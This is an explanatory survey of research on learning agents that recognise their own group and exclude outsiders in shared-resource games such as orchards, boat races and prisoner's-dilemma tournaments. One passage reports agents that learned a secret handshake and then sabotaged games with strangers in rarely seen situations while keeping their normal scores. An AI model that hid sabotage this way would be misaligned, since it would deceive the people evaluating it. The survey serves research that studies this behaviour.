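# Group recognition and exclusion among learning agents in shared-resource games

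## Shared-resource games, learning agents and what counts as group exploitation

Group recognition and exclusion can arise when software agents learn from reward alongside one another and compete for a scarce resource. Some agents learn to distinguish members of their own group from outsiders, act together and take more of the resource, leaving too little for the outsiders. Researchers study this behaviour in shared-resource games, which are simulations where several agents draw on one limited supply, so whatever one agent takes is unavailable to the others. The supply can be apples on a grid, electricity, network bandwidth or computing time.

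In an invented example whose parts come from published experiments, six agents share an orchard, three of them red and three blue. Each agent scores one point for every apple it picks and nothing for apples picked by others. Apples grow back faster where other apples still hang nearby. Each agent can also fire a beam that removes whoever it hits from the orchard for a while. At the start of training, all six wander about and pick at random. Many games later, the red agents move freely past one another in the richest corner and fire on any blue agent that comes close, so the blue agents pick apples elsewhere. Nobody programmed a rule about colour.

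### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, and in recent work the policy is usually a neural network. In *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025) started their agents with random networks that took the pixels of a simulated world as input. Learning gradually changed the networks until they detected whatever features of the scene mattered for reward, which can include a neighbour's colour.

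One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q_i(o,a)$ of the total future reward that agent $i$ will collect if it takes action $a$ after observing $o$. After each step the agent corrects the estimate:

$$Q_i(o,a) \leftarrow Q_i(o,a) + \alpha\left[r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(o',a') - Q_i(o,a)\right]$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward just received, $o'$ is the next observation, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries one at random. It needs this exploration because a red agent that never holds its fire near another red agent cannot learn what doing so is worth.

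In independent learning, each agent runs this procedure on its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. The alternative is to learn over everyone's joint action, but the number of joint actions grows quickly, and ten agents with five actions each already have 9,765,625 (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Because the other agents are learning too, an independent learner's environment keeps changing. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes independent learning as a kind of bounded rationality, since the agents do not reason about one another's learning. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the values an independent Q-learner learns depend on the actions the other agents chose during training. What a red agent has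 learned about sparing red agents therefore reflects how red agents behaved in the past, and it may be wrong once the other agents change. The procedure does not require the three agents to plan together or reach an agreement.

Some experiments instead use language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses actions based on a text description of the situation. These agents can play without training on the game itself.

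### The game in formal terms

The standard description of such a setting is the partially observable Markov game. It has $N$ agents and a set of states $\mathcal{S}$; a state of the orchard is the position of every agent and every apple. An observation function $O$ gives agent $i$ its private view $o^i = O(s,i)$ of state $s$. Each agent chooses an action from its own set $\mathcal{A}^i$, all at the same time. A transition function $\mathcal{T}$ then gives the probabilities of the next state, and agent $i$ receives its individual reward $r^i(s, a^1, \ldots, a^N)$, which may depend on what everyone did. A policy $\pi^i(a \mid o^i)$ gives the probability of each action after each observation. Each agent learns to maximise its own discounted return:

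$$V^i(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{\pi}}\left[r^i_0 + \gamma r^i_1 + \gamma^2 r^i_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r^i_t$ is the reward that agent $i$ receives at step $t$, and $V^i(s_0)$ is agent $i$'s expected total reward from the starting state $s_0$ when everyone follows the policies $\vec{\pi}$, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$. A common value of $\gamma$ is 0.99, which makes an apple 100 steps away worth about 0.37 of an apple now, and an apple 500 steps away worth less than 0.01. With this setting, rewards in the last part of a thousand-step game give agents little incentive at the start.

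The observation function matters for group behaviour because an agent can only recognise what it can observe. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) drew each agent as blue in its own view and red in its opponents' views, so an agent could not use colour to tell which of its rivals belonged with it. Köster and colleagues gave their agents fixed colours that all agents could see. Such a colour is a group mark, an observable feature that shows which group an agent belongs to.

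### The dilemma in the orchard

Economists call a supply like the orchard a common-pool resource. Fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems are the usual examples. Keeping others out is difficult or impossible, and every unit that one user takes leaves less for the rest. A renewable pool has a stock (the apples now hanging) and a flow (the apples that grow back), and the flow depends on the stock. In the game of Perolat and colleagues, an empty spot regrows its apple with probability 0.1 per step when more than four apples hang within two squares of it. The probability falls to 0.05 with three or four apples, to 0.01 with one or two, and to zero with none. A player who picks the last apple in a patch scores a point, but no apples grow back there for the rest of the game.

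An agent that picks an apple keeps the whole apple but bears only part of the lost regrowth. Suppose six agents share a patch equally, and picking one apple now means three fewer grow later. The picker gains one apple and loses half an apple from its own future harvest, so it picks, and the other five agents have the same reason to pick.

This is a social dilemma: everyone prefers general restraint to general greed, yet each agent has a reason to be greedy. For two players, Leibo and colleagues state it with four payoffs. $R$ is what each earns when both cooperate and $P$ what each earns when both defect. When only one defects, the defector earns $T$ and the cooperator $S$. The game is a social dilemma when

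$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S, \qquad \text{and } T > R \text{ (greed) or } P > S \text{ (fear)}.$$

The Prisoner's Dilemma with $R=3$, $P=1$, $S=0$ and $T=4$ meets all the conditions and includes both greed and fear. In a game of many steps, cooperation is a property of a whole policy rather than a single move. Leibo and colleagues therefore sorted policies by a measured behaviour, such as how often an agent fires its beam, played the peaceful ones against the aggressive ones, and checked whether the average payoffs met the same conditions.

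Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition to any number of players. They compare what one more player would earn by cooperating and by defecting, given how many of the others cooperate. Fear means defecting earns more when few others cooperate, and greed means it earns more when many do. They also separate commons dilemmas, such as the orchard, where the temptation is to deplete a shared resource, from public goods dilemmas, where the temptation is to let others provide one. These definitions remain in use. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) repeats the point that selfish acts bring immediate rewards while their collective effects take longer to develop. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) writes the greed and fear conditions separately for each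 agent, so they can cover agents with unequal payoffs.

The definitions cannot classify the red agents, though, because they count how many agents cooperate and ignore who cooperates with whom. A red agent that spares two neighbours and fires on three is cooperating with some agents and defecting against others.

### Measuring how the orchard fares

Perolat and colleagues, whose 2017 commons experiments introduced the usual measures, start from each agent's undiscounted return $R^i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r^i_t$ over a game of $T$ steps. (This $T$ is a length of time and has nothing to do with the temptation payoff above.) Write $W = R^1 + \cdots + R^N$ for the total harvest. Efficiency, equality and sustainability are then

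$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{W}{T}\right], \qquad E = 1 - \frac{1}{NW}\sum_{i<j} |R^i - R^j|, \qquad S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{t^1 + \cdots + t^N}{N}\right],$$

where the sum in $E$ takes each pair of agents once and $t^i$ is the average time at which agent $i$ collects its rewards. Their text describes $U$ as an average over players, but the formula divides by the number of steps, so $U$ is total reward per step. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. It equals 1 when all agents earn the same and falls to $1/N$ when one agent takes everything. As for sustainability, a steady harvest over 1,000 steps scores about 500, while a steady harvest that strips the orchard by step 200 scores about 100. A further measure, peace, is the average number of agents in play at each step, leaving out those that a beam has removed.

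Some invented harvests for the six agents over 1,000 steps give a feel for the numbers.

| Outcome | Apples per agent | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six show some restraint | 100 each | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| All six strip the orchard early | 30 each | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Three red agents exclude three blue ones | 180 red, 20 blue | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One strong agent excludes the other five | 340 for one, 52 for each other | 0.60 | 0.60 |
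| Three red agents exclude the blue ones and let the trees recover | 200 red, 50 blue | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The red group and the lone strong agent get identical efficiency and equality scores because these metrics measure how much the agents harvested and how unevenly, not who worked with whom.

### Recognition, coordination and harm

Group exploitation occurs when members of one group act together to exclude outsiders or take resources, and this leaves the outsiders worse off. Exclusion here means driving others away by force, blocking their path, or getting to the resource first. Identifying group exploitation requires separate evidence that the exclusion or taking happened, that group members acted together, and that outsiders were worse off as a result.

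An agent recognises groups if it treats its in-group (the agents that share its group) differently from its out-group (everyone else) when only group membership differs. The cleanest test is a probe trial, in which the experimenter switches off the agent's learning and gives it a controlled choice. Köster and colleagues placed a frozen copy of an agent in a small arena with one red and one blue agent, neither of which could move, and recorded which it approached. An agent indifferent to colour would approach its own colour half the time. Their agents leaned towards their own colour, although colour had no bearing on reward. Interactions in that game reward both sides, so the result is evidence of recognition but not of harm to outsiders. In *Emergent in-group bias*, a study of foraging robot swarms, in-group bias emerged without any visible tags when robots remembered individual partners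 and their tendency to interact depended on past meetings. A probe for such robots has to vary the partner's history rather than its colour.

Coordination means that the members' actions work because of one another, as when one red agent guards the entrance while another picks. To test for it, an experimenter can swap one member for an equally skilled agent from a different training run. If the three were coordinating, the remaining two should lose more than what the newcomer takes for itself. Coordination needs separate proof because learning often fails to produce it. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) reports that standard independent learners failed to form alliances in games where several players compete and the gains and losses sum to zero, and that they needed an added mechanism, contracts between pairs of agents.

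Harm requires a comparison. A low blue harvest might only mean that blue agents are slow or that the orchard is poor. The experimenter has to run the game again with equally skilled agents that ignore group membership in place of the red ones. If $B$ is the set of outsiders, $R^j_G$ the return of outsider $j$ with the group present and $R^j_0$ its return in the comparison run, the average loss per outsider is

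$$H = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B}\left(R^j_0 - R^j_G\right).$$

### Three look-alikes

When individual greed ruins a commons, hunger and often violence follow, even without groups. In one stage of training, the agents of Perolat and colleagues harvested so fast that they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random. Leibo and colleagues found that two agents, too few to form opposing groups, fired on each other more when apples were scarce. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) classifies the depletion of a common resource as conflict, which it defines as any outcome off the Pareto frontier when interests are partly shared. An outcome is on that frontier when nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A stripped orchard is off it, since restraint would have fed all six agents better. The red group's orchard may well be on it, because extra apples for the blue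 agents might have to come out of the red group's harvest. A search for outcomes that could be better for everyone can therefore miss group exploitation.

A single strong agent can also look like group exploitation. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, that agent learned to hold a territory and keep the others out. It gained from excluding them, but it had no fellow members to recognise or coordinate with. Comparing returns agent by agent, or counting how often each agent fires, will usually reveal such a case.

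Agents with similar policies are harder to distinguish from a group because they may move together simply by responding in the same way to the same events. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language-model agents repeatedly decide whether to request a unit of a limited supply, and they call the resulting behaviour types "tribes". The agents could not communicate and did not know one another's identities. Each saw past attendance totals and its own results, so it could not pick out fellow members. Mori and Johnson used statistical clustering to sort 154 agents from 43 runs into types, so most members of a "tribe" never met in a game. They attribute the joint movement to similar reasoning over a shared history. Their results are evidence of correlated behaviour, and showing anything more would require a probe that changes only the identity of the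 other agents.

### Outsiders' losses and total welfare

Whether a group's conduct is anti-social depends on how much outsiders lose and how total welfare changes, and outsiders can lose even when total welfare rises. In the last row of the table, the red agents let their corner recover. The total harvest is 750 apples, compared with 600 when all six agents show some restraint, but each blue agent's harvest falls from 100 to 50. Perolat and colleagues saw a related effect in training, where efficiency and sustainability rose while peace declined, because agents removed by a beam cannot pick apples and the trees have time to recover.

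The choice of comparison run can also change whether exclusion counts as harm. If all six agents would otherwise have stripped the orchard, leaving the same blue agents with 30 apples, then the 50 they get under exclusion makes them better off. A claim of harm therefore means little unless it includes what would have happened without the group.

Sometimes a group only transfers apples from outsiders to its members. The third row of the table is such a case, and economists call the human version rent seeking. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists it among the ways in which better cooperation can hurt outsiders. The paper also offers the hypothesis that large, widespread gains in the ability to cooperate tend to raise overall welfare, because cooperation benefits the cooperators directly while harm to the excluded is a second-order effect. This is plausible when nearly everyone belongs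 to the cooperating group, but with three agents in the corner and three outside it, half the population is excluded, and their losses are as direct as the group's gains.

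## How agents learn to recognise and prefer their own group

The red agents in the orchard cannot spare one another until training gives them a reason to notice colour. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Learning agents that acquire representations of social groups*, argued that deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network, lets representations of social groups form on their own, with little hand engineering. Experiments now directly support this for visible marks. Agents can also recognise one another by how they play, without any mark, but in the best-known example human programmers wrote the signal.

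### Unequal experience and colour

Köster and colleagues trained eight red and eight blue agents, each with its own network. Eight agents play in any one game, in a two-dimensional world where red, green and blue resources appear at random. An agent collects a resource by walking over it, and a headband then shows the others that it is ready to interact. Its beam, unlike the one in the orchard, does no damage. When the beam reaches a nearby agent that is also ready, the two earn a reward that depends on how well their collections match:

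$$\text{reward} \propto x_{\text{red}}\,y_{\text{red}} + x_{\text{green}}\,y_{\text{green}} + x_{\text{blue}}\,y_{\text{blue}}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ count the resources each agent has collected. If both agents have four green resources, the product is 16. If one has four green and the other has four blue, it is 0. The formula does not include the colour of the agents' bodies. After scoring, both agents freeze for 16 frames, disappear for 50 and return to the game.

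The agents played on two servers. The same-colour server drew all eight players from one population. The mixed server drew from both, in a ratio that the experimenters varied from 8:0, where red and blue never met, to 4:4. In the default setting of 6:2, an agent spent about half its games on each server. On the mixed server, it had a three-in-four chance of being in the majority, where five of its seven fellow players shared its colour, and a one-in-four chance of being in the minority, where only one did. On average, $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac57+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac17=\tfrac47$ of its fellow players on the mixed server shared its colour, and 79% did across both servers. The same calculation gives 100% at 8:0, 88% at 7:1, 73% at 5:3 and 71% at 4:4, so agents played mostly with their own colour even in the most mixed condition.

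A much simplified learner shows why this matters. Suppose an agent estimates the reward $V_c$ for approaching an agent of colour $c$, where there are two colours. Both estimates start at zero, and each interaction updates the estimate for that colour by $V_c \leftarrow V_c + 0.1\,(r - V_c)$. Interactions with either colour give the same reward, $r=1$, so after $n_c$ interactions with colour $c$ the estimate is $1-0.9^{\,n_c}$. If four in five interactions are with the agent's own colour, the estimates develop as follows.

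| Interactions so far | With own colour | With other colour | Estimate for own | Estimate for other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Both colours are equally good partners, and the agent eventually learns this. But for a long time it associates its own colour with reward more strongly than the other, because it has had more practice with its own. If the agent acts on this difference, it seeks out its own colour, so it meets the other even less often and takes longer to correct the difference. Köster and colleagues used agents with neural networks and a more elaborate learning rule, but they similarly explain that agents learn a group's true value sooner when they have more experience with it.

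Their results fit it well. They measured bias every 5 million training steps with the probe trials described earlier. Bias was at its maximum at 8:0. When agents had any exposure to the other colour, bias appeared early and then declined, and agents with more exposure showed less bias over the whole of training. Agents also interacted more within their colour than across it during the training games. Even the two agents in the minority did so, although such counts depend on how one calculates chance.

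The experimenters then replaced the red and blue with two distinct purples, and then with two more similar ones. The bias shrank at each step. A plausible reason is that a network that has learned to approach one shade responds in nearly the same way to a similar shade, so experience with one group also shapes its response to the other.

Two further layouts separate seeing the other group from interacting with it. In the first, a wall divided the groups. Agents could see the other colour but not reach it, and their bias was very high. In the simplified learner, this corresponds to an estimate for the other colour that never changes from its starting value. The second layout split the world into eight cells. Seven had starting places for only one red and one blue agent, so most agents had a partner of the other colour or no partner. The bias disappeared there, except at 8:0, where the other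 colour was absent.

One rival explanation is that an agent's colour was relevant to its partner's reward. Since matching collections earn more, the red agents might have settled on gathering green resources and the blue agents on gathering blue ones, so that meeting an agent of one's own colour really did bring a higher reward. Köster and colleagues repeated every mixing ratio with only one resource colour per game, so no such convention could form. Any bias that persists in that version must come from familiarity, and their claim that unequal experience is sufficient depends on this control.

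Unlearning was slow and did not depend on one agent alone, because an agent without bias can find its partners already busy with one another. When the experimenters put agents trained only at 4:4, without the same-colour server, among agents from the 6:2 condition, the evenly trained agents also interacted more within their own colour. Köster and colleagues' design still favoured recovery, since no agent could shut another out permanently and both colours remained equally rewarding. In a commons where agents can drive others away, contact might never become frequent enough for the agents' estimates to converge.

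Both parties to an interaction gain, so an agent that prefers its own colour takes nothing from the other group. A blue agent loses at most some opportunities to trade.

These results don't show whether the agents prefer their own colour or only the familiar one, because the two coincided. In *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023) raised four orange and four blue virtual fish in separate tanks, so the two coincided again. The fish were rewarded only for curiosity, through a bonus that grows with the error in the network's own predictions. After training, each fish swam in a tank between a familiar-coloured and an unfamiliar-coloured shoal, with its learning switched off. The paper reports that the fish spent 85.9% of their time near the familiar colour on average, though the individual results it gives imply an average of at most about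 85%. Five of the eight spent over 90% of their time there, and the other three between 55% and 63%. When all eight shared one tank, each stayed closer to its own colour.

The experiment with real zebrafish that McGraw and colleagues copied did separate the two explanations. The fish preferred the pigment they had grown up with, whatever their own pigment was. If learning agents behave the same way, a red agent trained only among blue ones would favour blue. Neither simulation tested this, but the simplified learner above would certainly favour blue, because it does not use the agent's own colour.

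### Telling one outsider from another

Köster and colleagues studied individuation, the ability to tell apart members of a group that share a colour. They gave each agent one distinctive pixel and used the 7:1 mixing ratio. They also made one agent in each group a worse partner: interacting with it froze both agents for longer than the usual 16 steps. A new probe trial let agents choose between this partner and a plain figure of the same colour. An agent that always chose the plain figure had learned to recognise the bad partner.

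When the extra freeze caused by a bad partner was short, agents did not learn to avoid that partner in either group, and when it was long, they learned to do so in both. At intermediate freeze times, they could often pick out the bad partner among agents of their own colour but not among those of the other colour, which they had met less. When the pixel was darker and less conspicuous, agents needed a longer freeze to discriminate equally well.

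Colour bias was larger in runs where agents were much better at telling members of their own group apart than members of the other group. The correlation was 0.63 with the brighter pixel and 0.58 with the darker one, over 13 runs in each case. Köster and colleagues interpret this as undue generalisation. In their account, an agent that cannot pick out the one bad blue partner lowers its opinion of blue agents in general, but when a red partner is bad, it lowers its opinion of that partner only.

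The interpretation is reasonable, but 13 runs are too few to establish it. A standard 95% interval around 0.63 runs from about 0.12 to 0.88, and one around 0.58 runs from about 0.04 to 0.86. The freeze time also differed between runs and may have affected both quantities. Chance differences in how often the two colours met may have done the same, since fewer meetings would leave agents both worse at individuation and more biased.

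### When outsiders count as one individual

Montrey and Shultz (2019), in *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, built agents that could not tell outsiders apart and studied how this affected cooperation. The term "outgroup homogeneity bias" comes from psychology and refers to people's tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own.

Their model has 1,000 individuals in two arbitrary groups, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with ten fixed neighbours. Cooperating costs a player $c=1$ and gives its partner $b=3$. For each partner $i$, an individual estimates the probability $p_i$ that the partner cooperates when it cooperates itself, and the probability $q_i$ that the partner cooperates when it defects:

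$$p_i = \frac{n_{CC}+1}{n_{CC}+n_{CD}+2}, \qquad q_i = \frac{n_{DC}+1}{n_{DC}+n_{DD}+2}$$

The counts $n$ record past rounds, with the individual's own move first and the partner's second. The individual cooperates if $p_i b - c > q_i b$ and defects otherwise, with a 1% chance of making the opposite move by mistake. These are Bayesian learners rather than reinforcement learners because they keep an explicit model of each partner and use it to calculate the better move.

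A new agent starts with $p_i=q_i=0.5$. Cooperating then looks worth 0.5 and defecting 1.5, so it defects, as does nearly every other agent. After five rounds of mutual defection, $q_i$ has fallen to $1/7$ and defecting looks worth only 0.43, so the agent tries cooperating. Once both agents cooperate, $p_i$ rises and they continue to cooperate. Without any perceptual bias, cooperation settled at about 84%, equally high within and between groups.

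Montrey and Shultz then had each individual keep a single pair of estimates for the whole out-group. With about five outsiders among its ten neighbours, an individual gathers its five defections almost at once, so cooperation with outsiders rises faster at first, but the rise does not last. When an in-group neighbour defects, the individual lowers its opinion of that neighbour alone, and the pair can later recover, but when an outsider defects, the individual lowers its opinion of every outsider. It then starts defecting against outsiders who had cooperated, and they respond by defecting against its whole group. Cooperation between groups collapsed in these cascades, while cooperation within groups persisted.

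The collapse was milder with more groups, because fewer of an individual's neighbours then belonged to the same group and could suffer for one another's behaviour. A higher ratio of benefit to cost also helped. Having fewer neighbours helped with twenty groups but made little difference with two, even when each individual had only three neighbours.

The mechanism resembles what Köster and colleagues suggest for their 7:1 runs. Together, the studies suggest that agents who have little contact with a group are poor at telling its members apart, and that this leads to hostility towards the whole group. No single experiment has shown the full sequence. Here, unlike in the colour experiment, outsiders lose cooperation they would otherwise have received. But both groups lose it alike, and the members of a group never act together, since each responds only to its own neighbours.

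### Colour as a guess about quality

In both of those studies, the group mark did not predict how good a partner an agent would be. If blue agents were worse partners on average, a reward-seeking agent would have a reason to judge partners by colour. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging an individual by a visible feature that correlates with a hidden quality.

*Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) studied this with a boat race. Six players pair up in boats and row across a river to reach apples. A player can paddle, which is fast but brings a penalty if its partner doesn't paddle too, or flail, which is slow but safe. When most players paddle, paddling earns more. A newcomer who joined three paddlers and two flailers earned on average about 800 as a paddler and 490 as a flailer. Each player is purple or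 teal and wears a badge that identifies it for one episode.

The researchers trained each learner among 20 fixed bots, half of them reliable paddlers and half flailers, half purple and half teal. Across eleven communities they varied how closely colour went with behaviour, from all purple bots paddling to all teal bots paddling, with no connection in the middle. They then tested each learner for 50 episodes among unfamiliar bots whose colour had no connection with their rowing. For each race they counted how often the learner shared a boat with each kind of bot and computed a discrimination index:

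$$\mathcal{D} = |P_{p,c}-P_{t,c}| + |P_{p,d}-P_{t,d}| - |P_{p,c}-P_{p,d}| - |P_{t,c}-P_{t,d}|$$

The subscripts stand for purple or teal and for cooperator (paddler) or defector (flailer). A learner that shared a boat with 20 purple paddlers, 20 purple flailers, 5 teal paddlers and 5 teal flailers has chosen by colour and ignored behaviour, and its index is $15+15-0-0=30$. With 20 paddlers and 5 flailers of each colour, the index is −30. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues calculate that a learner with no preference would nearly always fall between −10 and 10.

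All learners from strongly biased communities had positive indices. The index rose roughly in a straight line with the bias of the training community. The researchers had expected a threshold, because in theory a reward maximiser should fully exploit any correlation it can detect. Average indices differed somewhat between learners without memory and those with an LSTM, a network component that carries information from one step to the next.

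| Memory | Races per episode | Index in first race | Index in last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Yes | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Yes | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Learners with memory discriminated less by the last race, while those without it discriminated more. But even the learners with memory did not reliably pair with good rowers after seven races, although the badges and boat speeds gave them enough information to do so.

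This failure greatly reduced the points an agent could expect. Suppose, in the researchers' mathematical model, that two cooperating partners earn 3 points each, a cooperator with a defecting partner earns 0, and the first partner cooperates with probability one half. Over eight interactions, an agent that chooses by colour and never leaves a partner expects 12 points out of a possible 24. An agent that drops defectors and draws again from the same colour expects about 21, and one that watches everybody and chooses only known cooperators expects 22.5. The trained learners behaved most like the agent that never leaves a partner.

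The agents learned to prefer the colour of good rowers, which need not be their own. This preference becomes in-group bias when a learner's own group has supplied the better partners, as it might when members have already learned to work together. Statistical discrimination should also be harder to unlearn than the bias Köster and colleagues found. More contact corrects a wrong estimate, but an agent in a biased community already has an accurate estimate of the average, which further contact confirms. The agent needs practice in judging individuals. The harm also falls differently, since a good rower of the unfavoured colour may lose partners through no fault of its own, even when no group's members act together.

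### The secret handshake

Agents without visible marks can still recognise each other by distinctive behaviour. Robson (1989) gave this idea its standard form, the secret handshake, in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*. He was interested in populations stuck in a poor but stable arrangement. The 1990 journal version introduces a mutant that can send a signal without lowering its own payoff and looks for the same signal in each opponent.

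An example with invented payoffs shows how the mutant succeeds. Two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone cooperator earns 0 while its defecting partner earns 1. In a population of defectors everybody earns 1, and a mutant that simply cooperates earns 0. Now let the mutant cooperate only with those who give the signal and defect against the rest. If mutants make up a share $x$ of the population, each earns on average

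$$(1-x)\cdot 1 + x\cdot 3 = 1+2x,$$

which is more than the residents' 1 however few mutants there are. The residents earn exactly what they did before, so recognition has produced cooperation without harming anyone outside the group, except that the residents now fall behind and natural selection removes them. In this game an impostor that gives the signal and then defects earns 1 from the mutants where it could have earned 3, so imitation does not pay. In a prisoner's dilemma it would, because there a defector does best against a cooperator.

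A team from the University of Southampton used the most famous handshake in practice when it won a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament in 2004. Researchers could enter more than one program, and 60 of the 223 entries came from Southampton, according to the press report *New Tack Wins Prisoner’s Dilemma*. The programs could not communicate outside the game. They recognised one another by a specific sequence of moves at the start of each game (University of Southampton, 2004), which was five to ten moves long according to the press report.

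Rogers, Dash and colleagues later set out the method in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament* (2007). Each pair of programs plays 200 rounds. In each round, both programs get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the other gets 0. A team member opens with a code word, a fixed string of cooperations and defections that it plays whatever its opponent does. It also compares the opponent's moves with the codes it knows. One member is the leader. The others cooperate with the leader while it defects against them, and they defect against any program they do not recognise.

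With a ten-move code, 190 rounds remain after the signal. The points from those rounds are as follows.

| Pairing | Points for each side over 190 rounds |
|---|---|
| Two team members cooperate | 570 and 570 |
| Leader exploits a feeder | 950 and 0 |
| Feeder and outsider both defect | 190 and 190 |
| Feeder defects, outsider keeps cooperating | 950 and 0 |

The leader gets 380 more points by exploiting a feeder than by cooperating with it. The feeder loses 570, so the team as a whole is 190 points worse off, but the strategy makes sense when only first place counts. An outsider can get at most 190 points from a feeder, compared with 570 from a cooperative opponent. By the harm measure $H$ from the previous section, a cooperative outsider therefore loses at least 380 points in each match against a feeder.

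A longer code is harder to match by chance but uses up more rounds. A player moving at random matches a given five-move code once in 32 games and a ten-move code once in 1,024. Noise in the tournament also changed about one move in ten. A ten-move code then arrives intact with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, and both codes in a pair arrive intact only about 12% of the time. Rogers and colleagues recognised this as the problem of sending a message over an unreliable line, and they used error-correcting codes, which still identify the sender after some moves have gone wrong. In their experiments, a team could improve its leader's chances while making up less than about 15% of the players.

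*Mr. Nice Guy and the Cosa Nostra* describes a team of cooperating strategies, like Southampton's, that Slany and Kienreich submitted to the 2004 and 2005 competitions. Such teams clearly recognise their own members, coordinate with them and harm outsiders, but people designed all three behaviours. The tournaments show that a handshake benefits a team once it exists, but not whether training would produce one.

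### Handshakes that training produced

Evolutionary training can produce strategies that recognise their own kind. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, compared 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma using a Moran process, a model from biology. In this process, each player in a small population of fixed size plays all the others. One player, chosen with a probability proportional to its score, then produces a copy, which replaces a player chosen at random. This repeats until only one strategy is left.

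The team trained three new strategies, each a small machine with 8 or 16 internal states. An evolutionary algorithm made random changes to the machines and kept those most likely to take over a population when they started as half of it. The method did not specify any signals, but two of the three strategies developed a handshake. One opens by cooperating twice and then defecting, cooperates with any opponent that does the same, and defects against almost all others. The other opens by cooperating and then defecting. When it meets its own copy, it defects once more and cooperates from then on. The third strategy, which was trained in the smallest population and with 1% noise, has no handshake and cooperates with any opponent that cooperates.

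The training goal explains much of why handshakes emerged. A strategy that has to take over a population benefits when its copies score high and its rivals score low, and a handshake helps with both. Handshake strategies were the best at resisting invasion. They were worse at invading, because a lone newcomer has no copies to cooperate with. In populations of seven, neither of the two trained handshake strategies was among the sixteen best invaders, whereas the trained strategy without a handshake came ninth. The best invaders had evolved to maximise their own total score, and they cooperated widely. An agent in the orchard also maximises its own score, so the result gives no strong reason to expect handshakes there.

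Reinforcement-learning agents have also learned handshakes when trained to score badly with strangers. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) deals with cooperative games that have several workable conventions, such as which player takes which task. To obtain agents with different conventions, researchers can reward a new agent for scoring well with its own training partner and penalise it for scoring well with agents from earlier runs. They hope the agent will learn a new way of playing, but it can instead learn to use a handshake to identify its partner and sabotage the game if the partner is a stranger. The paper points out that a good policy leaves many situations unspecified because they rarely arise between regular partners. The agent can use these situations for the handshake and the sabotage while barely lowering its normal score.

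One remedy is to train agents in situations that are equally likely to have come from play with a partner or with a stranger, so that the situation doesn't reveal which one an agent is playing with. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) measured sabotage by drawing a boundary around the playing area and ending the game whenever an agent left it, which gave agents an easy way to spoil games with strangers. The study trained eight agents with each of three methods and recorded how often games between strangers ended early. The method that simulated new play from every situation the agents had reached, with partners and with strangers, produced less sabotage than the two older methods, and its agents scored about as well with their own partners as agents trained by the older methods did.

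These agents recognised strangers and harmed them, which shows that agents can learn a handshake, but their training rewarded the harm. No experiment yet appears to have shown independent learners, rewarded only for their own harvest, inventing a handshake and using it to keep others from a shared resource.

### Working out who the partner is during play

The closest recent work is *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026). Its agents play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earn 1 point each, two defectors earn 0, and a lone defector earns 2 while its partner loses 1. Half of a learner's training games are against another learner, and half are against simple fixed programs. Each program has its own random probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The learner is not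 told which kind of opponent it has. Its network reads the whole history of the game so far, and it has to work out from the opponent's moves how best to respond. The researchers call this in-context learning, because the agent adapts within a game while its network's weights stay fixed.

Learners trained on this mixture came to cooperate with each other. The researchers then repeated the training but gave each learner information about its opponent at the start. For a fixed program, this was its full set of cooperation probabilities. For another learner, it was all zeros, to mark it as a learner. The learners then ended in mutual defection, as they also did when the researchers removed the fixed programs from the training mixture.

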